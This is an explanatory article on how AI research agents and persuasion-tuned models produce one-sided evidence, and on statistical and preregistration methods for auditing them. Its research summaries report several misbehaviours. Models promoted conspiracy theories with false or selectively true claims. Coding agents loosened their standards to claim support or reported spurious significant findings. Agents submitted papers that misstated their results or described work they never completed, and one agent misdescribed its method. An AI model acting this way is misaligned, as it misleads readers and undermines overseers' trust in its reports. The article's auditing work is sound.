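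*DeepFact* also tested how well specialists can do this kind of checking. PhD students judged claims from reports in their own fields, and the researchers hid claims with known answers among them. The students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. In the final test set, the researchers had inserted errors into 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so rejecting every one would have scored about 84%. The students evidently accepted many false claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds, in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of AI checkers.

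The inserted errors included swapped authors, changed numbers and overstated conclusions, so the test doesn't measure how well experts notice missing studies. Missing studies may well be harder to notice, since they leave no suspicious sentence to examine.

Huang and colleagues' AI checker searches beyond a report's reference list. It agreed with the benchmark on 83.4% of claims, compared with 58.5% for the best of the older tools that match short snippets of text. The checker cost about $1.16 per claim, or roughly $350 for a report with 300 claims.

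Even this kind of check can miss cherry-picking, because it judges one sentence at a time. "A 2019 trial found liver damage" can be true, relevant and undisputed, and so can five more sentences like it. The check can catch the problem only if the report also states that the substance is harmful. If the report leaves readers to draw that conclusion themselves, every sentence can pass.

### A model told to persuade

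A model can also select evidence because it is instructed to win an argument. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again.

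The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One had almost no safeguards, one was the standard model, and one was the standard model with an added instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker with web access rated the model's claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and claims below 40 counted as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | Average accuracy of claims for | False claims for |
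|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.55 | −11.0 | 85.6 | 5.9% |

Telling the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by almost two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to argue against the theories. This is encouraging because the safeguard is only a few lines of text. But belief still rose, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 6.6 points.

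The average of 4.55 also combines two very different kinds of conversation. In 14.8% of conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory. It often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Belief must have risen by nearly 8 points in the rest to produce the overall average. Costello and colleagues likewise report that the model kept 64% of the standard model's effect when it did try to persuade. Much of the benefit therefore came from conversations in which the model abandoned its task.

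Costello and colleagues explain the remaining effect by distinguishing local truth from global truth. An argument is locally true if each of its claims is true, and globally true if its overall conclusion is. For example, someone could argue that the moon landings were fake by pointing out that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first landing. Both points are true, but the argument misleads because it leaves out that the astronauts brought back rocks and that other countries tracked the flights. Psychologists call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

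The experiment doesn't show how persuasive paltering is when every claim is true, because some of the claims were still false. The model made about twelve checkable claims per conversation, so a false-claim rate of 5.9% means roughly seven false claims in every ten conversations. A single invented document could account for much of the persuasion. Another AI did the fact-checking, and a claim that scores 60 doesn't count as false, though it is hardly accurate. The researchers also recruited participants separately for each experiment, so the fall from 11.9 to 4.55 does not come from one randomised comparison.

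Other results suggest that false claims were not essential. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points with the standard model, almost the same as its overall average, and by 5.1 points with the model told to be accurate. The researchers did not assign conversations to this quarter at random, and people with more plausible theories may have ended up in it. But if persuasion had depended mainly on falsehoods, these conversations should have been much less effective.

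The fourth experiment explicitly allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories they promoted by 23.2, 20.9 and 16.1 points, respectively. Claude was at least as persuasive as the other two, although about 41% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

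Conspiracy theories are hard to argue for truthfully because there is often little real evidence to select. The fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories as false. A scientific literature offers much more evidence to select from, since some properly conducted studies will report harm even from a safe substance. Selecting true evidence might therefore work better against a scientific consensus than it did here, though the experiment did not test this.

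Correcting a truthful but one-sided case may also be harder. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. When the individual claims are true, there is little to rebut, so a correction would have to find and supply the missing evidence instead.

A developer could also produce this behaviour without telling the model to persuade. Research suggests that these models persuade mainly by presenting large amounts of relevant evidence. A model rewarded in training for changing people's minds, or for writing reports that readers found convincing, could learn to choose whatever evidence is most persuasive.

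### What developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models that cover misleading people through selective use of facts. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Claude should not try to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It should also base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even if this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. Claude may therefore disagree with an official consensus, but it should not hide the evidence for that consensus to do so.

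OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, takes a similar position. By default, a model should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. OpenAI also lists selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as ways a model might wrongly steer someone. When views differ, the model should explain how much support each one has and give each attention in proportion. This leaves room to disagree with an official body, but a view with little support should get little space.

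Both companies let users ask for one-sided writing, such as a persuasive essay or one side of a debate. This is reasonable because the person asking knows what they asked for, but later readers may not. A user could request the best case against a consensus, remove the request and publish the result as an AI's independent assessment. This would mislead readers even if the model had followed its developer's rules throughout.

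The rules also apply more clearly to persuasion than to poor searching. An agent that never found the contrary studies isn't deliberately withholding them. It could still break the rule about confidence by presenting six studies as though it had surveyed the field. To comply, it would need to recognise how narrow its search was, but the agents in *DRNoise* often accepted an answer without checking whether they had enough evidence.

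Models do not always follow their developers' rules. In a study by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction to promote conspiracy theories in 97% of its conversations with participants, and many of its claims were false.

### Can a reader tell which route produced a report?

An agent that searched for "toxicity" and stopped after finding six studies could write the same report as a model that read all sixty studies and was told to argue that the substance is harmful.

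Answers can be one-sided without sounding highly confident. In *DeepTRACE*, Copilot's research mode was one-sided on 94.8% of the debate questions, but none of those answers received the highest rating for confidence. Readers also aren't very good at noticing when a model is pushing a conclusion. In the first two conspiracy experiments, participants rated the model that argued for a theory about as unbiased as the one that argued against it. The model arguing against the theories also selected evidence for a conclusion, but in most cases that conclusion was true.

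A record of the agent's searches would reveal more, because it could show that the agent opened a contrary study and left it out. Such an omission would look suspicious but wouldn't prove that anyone had told the model to persuade. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax often opened evidence against the user's guess and sometimes still gave the wrong answer, without any instruction to argue for it. If a user tells an agent to search only for supporting studies, the record won't show any contrary study that the agent read and left out.

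Investigators would therefore need the search record, the user's prompts, and any instructions from the developer. The Grok 3 paper's authors refused to release the prompts.

Several causes may combine. A user who writes "I think the experts are wrong about this, can you check?" puts a conclusion into the query and also encourages a flattering answer. Xiao and Yu found that their results fit confirmation bias, trust in the user and flattery of the user about equally well. The right fix depends on the cause. An instruction to be truthful won't recover studies that the agent never found, and a wider search won't help if the model's task is to leave out contrary studies.

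## Can the missing evidence be estimated?

A reader who suspects that an AI's report is one-sided would want to know how much evidence it left out and whether the missing studies support or contradict its conclusion. Statisticians have methods for estimating both, developed for surveys and wildlife counts. How much these methods help depends on what the reader knows about the pool of studies the AI could have cited.

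### Correcting for a skewed search

The method in *Search Shapes Conclusions* applies to the easiest case, where an auditor has a list of every document the agent could have read. Each document has a score from −1 to 1 for the side it supports, and the auditor wants the average score of the whole pool. In the sixty-study example, a study that reports harm could score 1 and a study that finds none could score −1. Six studies report harm and 54 find none, so the pool average is (6 − 54) / 60 = −0.8. An agent that read only the six that report harm would get an average of 1.

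Pollsters face a similar problem when too many retired people answer their calls, and they fix it by giving each retired person less weight. An auditor can do the same with documents if the system recorded how likely the agent was to open each one:

Estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

- m̄ is the average predicted score of all N documents in the pool. A model makes the predictions before the search starts, so they cover documents that the agent never opens.
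- Yₜ − mₜ is the real score of the document opened in round t minus its predicted score, so it shows how far off the prediction was.
- pₜ is the recorded chance that the agent would pick that document in that round, and sₜ is the chance that the search would last that long. Dividing by them gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to reach.
- K is the largest number of rounds allowed. The Σ adds up the corrections from the rounds that took place.

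Suppose the agent opens one of the sixty studies, and its query makes each harm study twenty times as likely to come up as each of the others. It has a 69% chance of opening a harm study, so over many runs the average score of the studies it reads is about 0.38. If the predicted score is 0 for every study, the formula gives an estimate of 0.145 when the agent opens a harm study and −2.9 when it opens one of the others. Weighted by how often each happens, these estimates average exactly −0.8, the right answer.

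But no single run gives −0.8, and −2.9 isn't a possible average. Better predictions reduce the problem. If the model had predicted −0.8 for every study, the two possible estimates would be about −0.54 and −1.38. The method also moves each estimate roughly halfway back towards the prediction and limits it to the range from −1 to 1. These adjustments make estimates vary less between runs, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. Without them it would be, even with poor predictions, as long as the recorded chances are correct and the agent could have opened any document in the pool.

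The researchers tested the method on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 studies in the pools. Two language models each searched for four rounds, with the studies listed in different orders. In a second test, they ran a public agent, Open Deep Research, 216 times on 36 debatable claims, and the main results use only the first two documents it selected in each run. The table shows the average error and how much each estimate changed when supporting documents were listed first instead of opposing ones.

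| Estimate of the pool average | Error, medical questions | Change with order, medical questions | Error, public agent | Change with order, public agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction before adjustment | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| Correction after adjustment | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

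On the medical questions, the adjusted correction reduced the error by only about 9%. Without the adjustment, the correction did worse than averaging what the agent had read, probably because four documents are too few to correct from.

Most of the public agent's large improvement, from an error of 0.573 to 0.229, came from having information about the whole pool rather than from correcting the search. The prediction alone had an error of 0.240, although it ignored everything the agent read. Two documents are also a very small sample, which makes the uncorrected average look worse than it would after a normal search.

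A longer test on the same kind of claims, with up to ten rounds, was less favourable to the correction. It reduced the error from 0.411 to 0.310, but a cruder rule reduced it to 0.243. That rule moved the average of the documents read three-quarters of the way towards the typical answer for other questions. The correction was less sensitive to document order than the cruder rule, but it got the pool's overall direction (for, against or neutral) wrong 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the uncorrected average.

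The method also needs a fixed pool of documents and a recorded probability of drawing each one, which readers of a commercial agent's report don't have. In the public-agent test, the researchers replaced the agent's search tool with one that drew documents at random with known probabilities. An ordinary search engine mostly returns the same pages for the same query, and nobody has a list of all the other pages the agent might have found. A developer could build such a test for its own agent. But anyone with a pool of sixty studies could have a model read them all, so the correction is more useful for pools of thousands or when scoring a study takes an expert's time.

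Even an exact pool average can mislead. By default it gives a trial with seven patients the same weight as one with seven thousand, although an auditor can set different weights in advance. It also ignores how surprising each result is. If 19 of the sixty studies reported harm, the evidence would favour harm by about 2 to 1 under the example's assumptions, because a safe substance should produce only about six such studies. Yet the average would be about −0.37, which seems to favour safety.

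The corrected estimate also can't show how skewed the search was, because two searches skewed in opposite directions should give the same corrected answer. To measure the skew, the researchers did 4,800 more runs and, in some of them, replaced the agent's choices of documents with random ones. The difference between the chosen and random documents was fairly consistent across repeated runs. The effect of letting the agent decide when to stop was much less consistent. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent tends to pick one side needs an experiment like this.

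### When part of the pool is out of reach

An agent may be unable to open some documents, perhaps because they are behind a paywall or in a database it can't search. No weighting can correct for these, but an auditor who knows how many there are can calculate limits on the pool average. If a share ρ of the pool is out of reach, the pool average lies between (1 − ρ) × R − ρ and (1 − ρ) × R + ρ, where R is the average of the documents within reach. The pool average equals the lower limit if every unreachable document scores −1, and the upper limit if every one scores 1.

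Suppose the reachable documents average 0.4 and a quarter of the pool is out of reach. The true average then lies between 0.05 and 0.55, so the whole pool supports the same side on balance as the reachable documents. If 40% is out of reach, the range is −0.16 to 0.64, and the auditor can't tell which side the pool supports. At a reachable average of 0.4, the direction becomes uncertain once about 29% of the pool is out of reach. Even if every reachable document fully supports one side, the direction is uncertain once half the pool is out of reach.

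If ρ is correct, the range always contains the right answer, but it can be too wide to be useful. In one simulation in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The ranges contained the right answer all 16,000 times, but they covered about 96% of all possible answers.

When real omissions are unrelated to the studies' results, they usually do less damage than the worst case. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) recalculated 2,512 meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. Excluding every study not indexed in PubMed removed 11% of the studies. The pooled result changed by less than 5% in 81% of the meta-analyses, while about 10% of them either changed by at least 20% or lost all their data. The paper found no sign that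 the omissions favoured one side.

Cruder shortcuts changed the results more. When Marshall and colleagues kept only the largest trial in each meta-analysis, about a third of the results changed by 30% or more. So the number of missing studies is a poor guide to how much the conclusion would change.

An AI that selects studies for their results can come much closer to the worst case. A reader who knows that the pool has sixty studies, but has seen only the six that report harm, can work out that the average lies between −0.8 and 1, when the true average is −0.8, the lower end of that range.

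### What two searches both missed

Often nobody has a list of the pool or knows its size, but an auditor can estimate the size with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), C. G. J. Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Frederick Lincoln devised it independently in 1930 while counting waterfowl.

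Suppose one search finds 30 relevant studies and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second search found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it found the same share of all relevant studies, its 24 are 60% of the total, which should be 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together the searches found 36 different studies, so they missed about four.

The simple formula doesn't show how uncertain its estimate is, and it fails in extreme cases. For example, it gives an infinite pool if the searches have no studies in common. Webster and Kemp derive a better estimate of the number missed. If the searches find A and B studies, with C in common, the estimate is (A − C + 1) × (B − C + 1) / C. In this example it is about 5.1, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so it would not be surprising if the searches had missed only two studies or as many as nine.

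Both formulas assume that the searches are independent, meaning that a study found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. This assumption fails when some studies are easier to find than others. Suppose the pool has thirty well-known studies and thirty obscure ones, and each search has an 80% chance of finding each well-known study and a 20% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each search finds 30 studies, with about 20 in common, so the simple formula gives a total of about 44 instead of 60. The searches together miss about twenty studies, but the estimate implies that they miss only four or five.

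Searches tend to miss the same kinds of papers. Ewald (2022) looked at 265 references that searches had missed even though the databases contained them. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references the searches found, and a larger share were published before 1991. Searches that follow citations would also have tended to miss the papers that challenged the belief about beta amyloid in muscle, because hardly anyone cited them. Two AI models may also tend to select the same papers, so using a different model for the second search doesn't make it independent.

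The formula instead overestimates the total when the searches look for different things. Suppose one agent searches for studies that report harm and finds 8, while another searches for studies that report no harm and finds 40, with only two in common. The formula then estimates 160 studies, even if only 60 exist. A counter-search is therefore a poor way to estimate how much evidence is missing, even though it may be a good way to find that evidence.

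Two searches alone can't show whether they are independent. The figures of 30, 24 and 18 fit a pool of forty studies, but they fit a pool of sixty just as well if twenty are in journals that neither search covers. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that all such methods rely on an assumption that the data can't test, and that models that fit the data identically can give completely different totals. The paper recommends giving no estimate if no suitable assumption can be found.

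Webster and Kemp are more lenient, saying that when some papers are harder to find, a lower bound on the number missed is still better than no estimate. This seems reasonable as long as readers treat it as a lower bound. If two similar searches suggest that forty studies are missing, that is a serious warning about the report, but an estimate of two is only weak reassurance.

### How well has this worked on real reviews?

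Early results were encouraging. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) looked for randomised trials published in *Diabetic Medicine* from 1984 to 1994, using a Medline search and a hand search of the journal. The two searches found 158 articles between them, and the estimated total was 160 (95% confidence interval 158 to 164). Capture-recapture was well suited to this case because a hand search doesn't depend on how a database has indexed the journal.

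In another review, one author found 177 relevant papers and the other found 265, with 171 in common. Webster and Kemp estimate that the two authors missed about four. But both were reading through the same set of just over 8,000 papers, so the estimate doesn't include relevant papers outside that set.

Adding another source can change the estimate a great deal. Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, applied the method to a review of how hospitals measure the quality of trauma care. After searching two databases, they had 174 articles to read in full and an estimated total of 186 (confidence interval 180 to 194). A third database brought the number found to 186 and raised the estimated total to 236 (211 to 284). The two intervals don't overlap. A confidence interval allows for chance but not for a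 mistaken assumption about how the databases relate to each other.

Stelfox and colleagues found 40 studies that met the review's final criteria and estimated that three were missing. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture-mark-recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, had 42 articles at the full-text stage of an osteoporosis review and estimated a total of 49. Lane, Dykeman and colleagues (2013) included 38 articles in a review of critical care and estimated a total of 48, but their interval ran from 39 to 131, so they could have missed anywhere from one article to more than 90.

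The estimate also depends on the choice of statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* reports that Rücker and colleagues applied two models to each of two reviews. The models estimated 82 and 127 missing articles for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other.

None of these reviews can show which estimates were right, because nobody knew the true totals. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, avoided this problem by using 94 collections in which people had already labelled every relevant document. Five search methods, four using machine learning and one choosing at random, took turns selecting documents. The estimate depends on how many relevant documents were found by exactly one method and how many by exactly two. If most were found by only one, many more probably remain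 to be found.

In one example, the five methods had found 92 relevant documents after 500 readings. Of these, 40 had each been found by only one method, and 33 by exactly two. The formula adds 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24, to the 92, for an estimate of 116. The true total was 120, so the estimate was close.

Over 2,820 runs, however, the estimates were usually too low. Bron and colleagues stopped each search when the estimate suggested it had found 95% of the relevant documents. Only 10% or 19% of the searches had found that many, depending on the version of the formula, and the average search had found 84% or 88%. When they used the upper end of the confidence interval instead, 70% or 59% of the searches reached the 95% target.

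A much simpler rule, stopping after 200 irrelevant documents in a row, did better. It reached the 95% target in 89% of runs, with about as much reading as the best version of the formula. The rule ran on a more efficient search system, which may explain part of the difference, and it doesn't estimate what is missing. Still, the result suggests that a long run of searches that find nothing new can be at least as good a sign of completeness as a formula.

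An AI agent could calculate these estimates for its own report, but the reader would need the numbers behind them. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate how many distinct useful documents several sources held. The agent said it had used capture-recapture, but it had only scaled up from about thirty documents per source. It had also downloaded digital fingerprints that would have shown which documents were repeats, but it hadn't used them.

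In a corrected run, the agent drew 450 times from one source and saw 391 different documents, of which 336 appeared once and 51 twice. With these counts, readers can use the same formula as Bron and colleagues to estimate a total of about 1,500 documents. They can't check an estimate this way if a report leaves out the counts.

### Drawing a random sample

The simplest audit is to read a random sample of documents from the pool and check whether their findings point the same way as those of the studies the AI cited. The auditor can do this without knowing how the AI searched, but needs a list of the documents in the pool.

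A small sample can be enough when the citations are very one-sided, but smaller differences between the citations and the pool need larger samples. If six of the sixty studies report harm, there is about a 95% chance that a random sample of ten will include no more than two of them. If 36 of the sixty report harm, that chance is less than 1%. An auditor who finds one harm study in ten therefore has good reason to think that an AI's list of six studies, all reporting harm, doesn't represent the pool.

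The auditor, not the AI, should draw the sample before looking at any results. Otherwise the sample could be as selective as the reference list.

A random sample also solves the independence problem in capture-recapture. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines a source that may be skewed in any way with a random sample of the same population. Being in the first source doesn't change a case's chance of being in the random sample, so the two are independent by design. The paper applies this method to breast cancer patients in Atlanta, using routine reports of cancers that had returned and a review of medical records for 200 randomly selected patients.

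The same calculation can estimate how much counterevidence an AI left out. Suppose an AI cites ten studies from a pool of 60, six that reported harm and four that found none. An auditor draws 15 studies from the pool at random. One is a no-harm study that the AI cited. Of the other 14, 13 found no harm and one reported harm.

The pool contains 56 studies besides the four cited no-harm studies. If 13 in 14 of these found no harm, that is 52 studies, and adding the four cited ones gives an estimate of 56 no-harm studies. The true number is 54. The standard error is about 3.5 by the formula that Doerfler and colleagues recommend. Fifteen studies are enough to show that the AI left out about fifty that contradicted its argument, even though its six-to-four list looked fairly balanced.

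A mismatch like this doesn't prove the AI is wrong, because it might have cited six careful studies and left out 54 poor ones. A random sample would then contain mostly poor studies and seem to support the consensus. In that case, the AI should be able to state the standard it used, and the auditor can draw a new sample from only the studies that meet it. If the new sample still looks nothing like the reference list, the standard doesn't explain the omissions.

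### Unpublished studies and disputes over the pool

Capture-recapture can't count studies that nobody published, and a random sample of published ones shares the field's publication bias. In the earlier example, journals published only twenty of the sixty studies, including all six that found harm.

An auditor who knows how many unpublished studies exist can calculate a range for the overall average without seeing their results. The twenty published studies have an average score of −0.4. With forty more unpublished, the average for all sixty could be anywhere from −0.8 to about 0.53. This range includes the true figure of −0.8, but it is too wide to show which side the evidence favours. Often nobody knows how many unpublished studies there are, so even the range can't be calculated.

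People also disagree about which studies belong in the pool. Suppose an AI argues that 44 of the 54 studies that found no harm were too short to detect it. If the auditor removes them, six of the remaining sixteen studies report harm. With the same chances as before, the evidence now favours harm by about 14 to 1, whereas the full sixty overwhelmingly favoured safety. The AI could be right, because a study that ends before an injury has time to develop provides little evidence about whether the substance causes it. The AI could also have chosen the minimum length to get this result. To decide, the auditor needs to know how long the injury takes to appear, which the auditor can't learn by counting studies.

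The solar part of the Grok paper raises the same problem with a much smaller pool. Repeating its calculation with each of the 27 reconstructions of the Sun's output, and reporting every result, would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of reconstruction. But if the outlier was made up, as Gavin Schmidt says, it shouldn't be in the pool. Checking that would require examining how it was produced.

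## Would fixing the search protocol in advance help?

An AI can make its reference list one-sided by choosing what to cite after seeing what each study found. One remedy is to make it commit beforehand to a search protocol, a written set of rules for where to search, which queries to use, what to include, how to weigh it and when to stop. Preregistration means depositing the protocol with a date stamp before anyone knows the results of the search.

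### What a protocol fixes

Suppose again that six of sixty studies report harm from a safe substance. An AI arguing that the substance is harmful can produce a one-sided list in many ways without inventing anything, and each part of a protocol blocks one of them.

| What the protocol fixes | What the AI could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| The question | Switch from harm in people to harm in rats when the human studies disappoint |
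| The databases | Skip the one that holds most of the studies finding no harm |
| The exact queries | Add "toxicity", which brings up studies that report harm |
| The inclusion rules | Exclude studies as too short after seeing that they found nothing |
| The quality weights | Call a study weak because of its result |
| The stopping rule | Stop at the sixth study that reports harm |
| The result that would count against the thesis | Describe whatever turns up as support |

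An AI that hasn't stated what result would count against its thesis can follow every other rule and still claim success. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told two coding agents to look among defensible analyses for the result closest to a hypothesis. With one agent, the instruction changed the conclusions much more than the estimates behind them. In three runs, that agent openly loosened its standard. In one of them, it decided after the fact that 16 of 18 effects in the hypothesized direction counted as support. In another, it set aside the non-significant result of the test its own plan required and used a looser count. In the sixty-study example, the AI could register that fewer than 19 studies reporting harm would count against its thesis, because below that number the evidence favours safety.

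A protocol doesn't guarantee a fair search, because an AI could register a query full of words such as "injury" and follow it exactly. But readers could see that query, rerun it and try a neutral one.

Registration also helps an AI that is right about a neglected question and has cited the only ten studies on it. If the AI registered a broad search beforehand and found only those ten, readers have good reason to think there are no others.

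### How researchers register reviews

Medical researchers can register systematic reviews on PROSPERO, a free online register that opened in 2011. They enter the main features of a review before starting it, and each entry gets a unique number. According to *An assessment of the extent to which the contents of PROSPERO records …*, PROSPERO requires a minimum set of details, and journals such as the BMJ require registration. Cochrane publishes the protocols of its own reviews.

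A checklist called PRISMA-P sets out what a review's protocol should contain. Another, PRISMA-S, covers what reviewers should report about their searches afterwards, including the full query for each database exactly as they ran it. Readers who have both the protocol and the search report can compare the search with the plan.

Registered Reports go further, because outside reviewers see the plan before the results exist and can object if it is slanted.

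### Does registration change what researchers report?

The best-known evidence comes from clinical trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only two (8%) showed such a benefit.

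Registration may have caused some of this fall by making investigators name their main outcome beforehand. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so nearly half could have reported a success if their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results. This doesn't show that earlier investigators chose their outcomes that way. Seven of the 30 earlier papers never named a main outcome.

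Registration probably contributed to the fall, but it began at the same time as other changes, and the data can't separate their effects. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a further benefit harder to show. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a move away from placebos, which about 60% of trials used in both periods, but they say their design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

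### Departures that nobody mentions

Researchers often depart from registered plans without telling readers. Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010), in *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, compared 288 Cochrane reviews with their protocols. The outcomes differed in 64 reviews, and only four of those explained why. Kirkham and colleagues then asked the authors who had changed a main outcome why they did so. Of the 28 who could remember, eight had made the change after reading the trial results, and none of those eight reviews mentioned it.

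Outcomes that reviewers had added or promoted were 1.66 times as likely to give a significant result as unchanged ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49). This estimate is based on only 26 analyses of added or promoted outcomes, but it is what we would expect if some reviewers chose outcomes because of their results.

*Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication* (Siebert, Caquelin and colleagues, 2023) compared 97 Cochrane reviews with 97 others registered on PROSPERO. About 55% of the Cochrane reviews and 67% of the others changed the patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes or types of study specified in their protocols. The Cochrane authors did not report 42.6% of their changes, compared with 95.8% for the other authors. Since 2008, Cochrane has required authors to report changes, and its editors have checked since 2013. This probably explains part of the difference,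 although Cochrane may also attract more careful authors.

*Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, which covers a form of light therapy, reports a milder result. Only 29 of 129 registered reviews departed from their protocols, and only six did so in a major way. The most common change was searching an extra database, which is usually harmless unless reviewers do it only when the results from the planned databases disappoint them.

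A registered protocol is of limited use unless someone compares it with the finished work. A program could do much of this comparison for an AI's search, since it can easily check whether the agent ran the registered queries. Checking whether the agent applied the inclusion rules properly takes more judgement.

### A searcher that has already seen the results

Preregistration protects a study mainly because the data don't exist yet, as Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. A literature search covers studies that are already published, and a model may have learned many of their findings during training. It could use that knowledge to write a neutral-looking protocol that leads to a predetermined conclusion, perhaps by setting a minimum study length that excludes most of the studies that found no harm.

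Human reviewers have the same problem, since they usually know something about their field. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* suggests that careful early planning may reduce the influence of this prior knowledge. The problem could be worse for an AI, which may know far more of the literature than any one reviewer.

An AI can also run many searches privately and register the one that best supports its argument. Suppose each search returns ten of the sixty studies at random. Even though the substance is safe, about one search in 185 will return at least four studies that report harm. In a random sample that hadn't been picked from many, four such studies out of ten would favour harm by about 10 to 1. An AI that tries 100 searches has a 42% chance of finding at least one with four or more such studies, and one that tries 500 has a 93% chance. It can then register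 that query, run it again in public and get the same ten studies. Real queries aren't random, so an AI that learns which words return studies reporting harm would probably need fewer attempts.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes the same weakness in experiments on AI models, where another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. She proposes that researchers disclose how many versions they tried before registering. Disclosure helps when researchers are honest, but readers usually can't check the number. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that AI-assisted analysis leaves no audit trail unless the analyst builds one.

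AI agents select results when a user asks for something striking. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result 54 to 98% of the time, whereas an analysis fixed in advance would give one about 5% of the time.

Gunsilius and colleagues also found a way to detect this. They reset the agent, rerun it on random parts of the data, and compare how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks good with how often it picks that analysis overall. If the first rate is twice the second, a reported p-value of 0.04 becomes 0.08. An auditor might adapt this to literature searches by altering some of the studies' results and checking whether the agent writes different inclusion rules, though this could fail if the model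 has memorized the real results.

### Letting someone else write the protocol

If the arguing model can't be trusted to write a neutral protocol, another party can write it. For example, if the AI dismisses 44 of the no-harm studies as too short, a toxicologist who hasn't seen the results could set the minimum study length. If that minimum also excludes the 44 studies, the AI's objection becomes much more convincing.

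The other party may be biased too. A defender of the consensus could write a protocol that admits only frequently cited papers, which would have excluded the data that contradicted the accepted claim in Greenberg's muscle-disease case. A rule admitting every paper with data from patients' muscle would have included them. It would be fairer if a dissenter and a defender agreed on the rules before either ran the search. A second AI model is a weaker choice for the other party because it may have been trained on the same literature.

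Outsiders can set useful standards in advance, at least for experiments. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists to propose follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers, mostly their own, and to say what a successful follow-up would need. An AI turned their answers into detailed draft criteria, which the scientists corrected. Nine AI agents then each wrote 15 follow-up papers.

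When scientists later read some of these papers, they made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had met their goals. An AI grader using the earlier criteria agreed with all 41. It agreed with only 64% of their criticisms of broader scientific quality, counting only those the criteria covered. Criteria written in advance seem to work well for specific requirements, but they don't replace an expert's judgement of a paper as a whole.

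### What a finished manuscript hides

A good protocol is of little use if the AI ignores it and readers can't tell. Lee and colleagues required each agent to submit its code and records along with its paper, so they could compare each paper with what the agent had done. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed this integrity check. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper reported work the agent had not completed. Someone who read only the manuscript could not have made these comparisons.

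The agent often failed to supply adequate files or records of the kinds the scientists had asked for, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a list of what it had tried. This happened in 128 submissions. A registered literature search would need much the same records.

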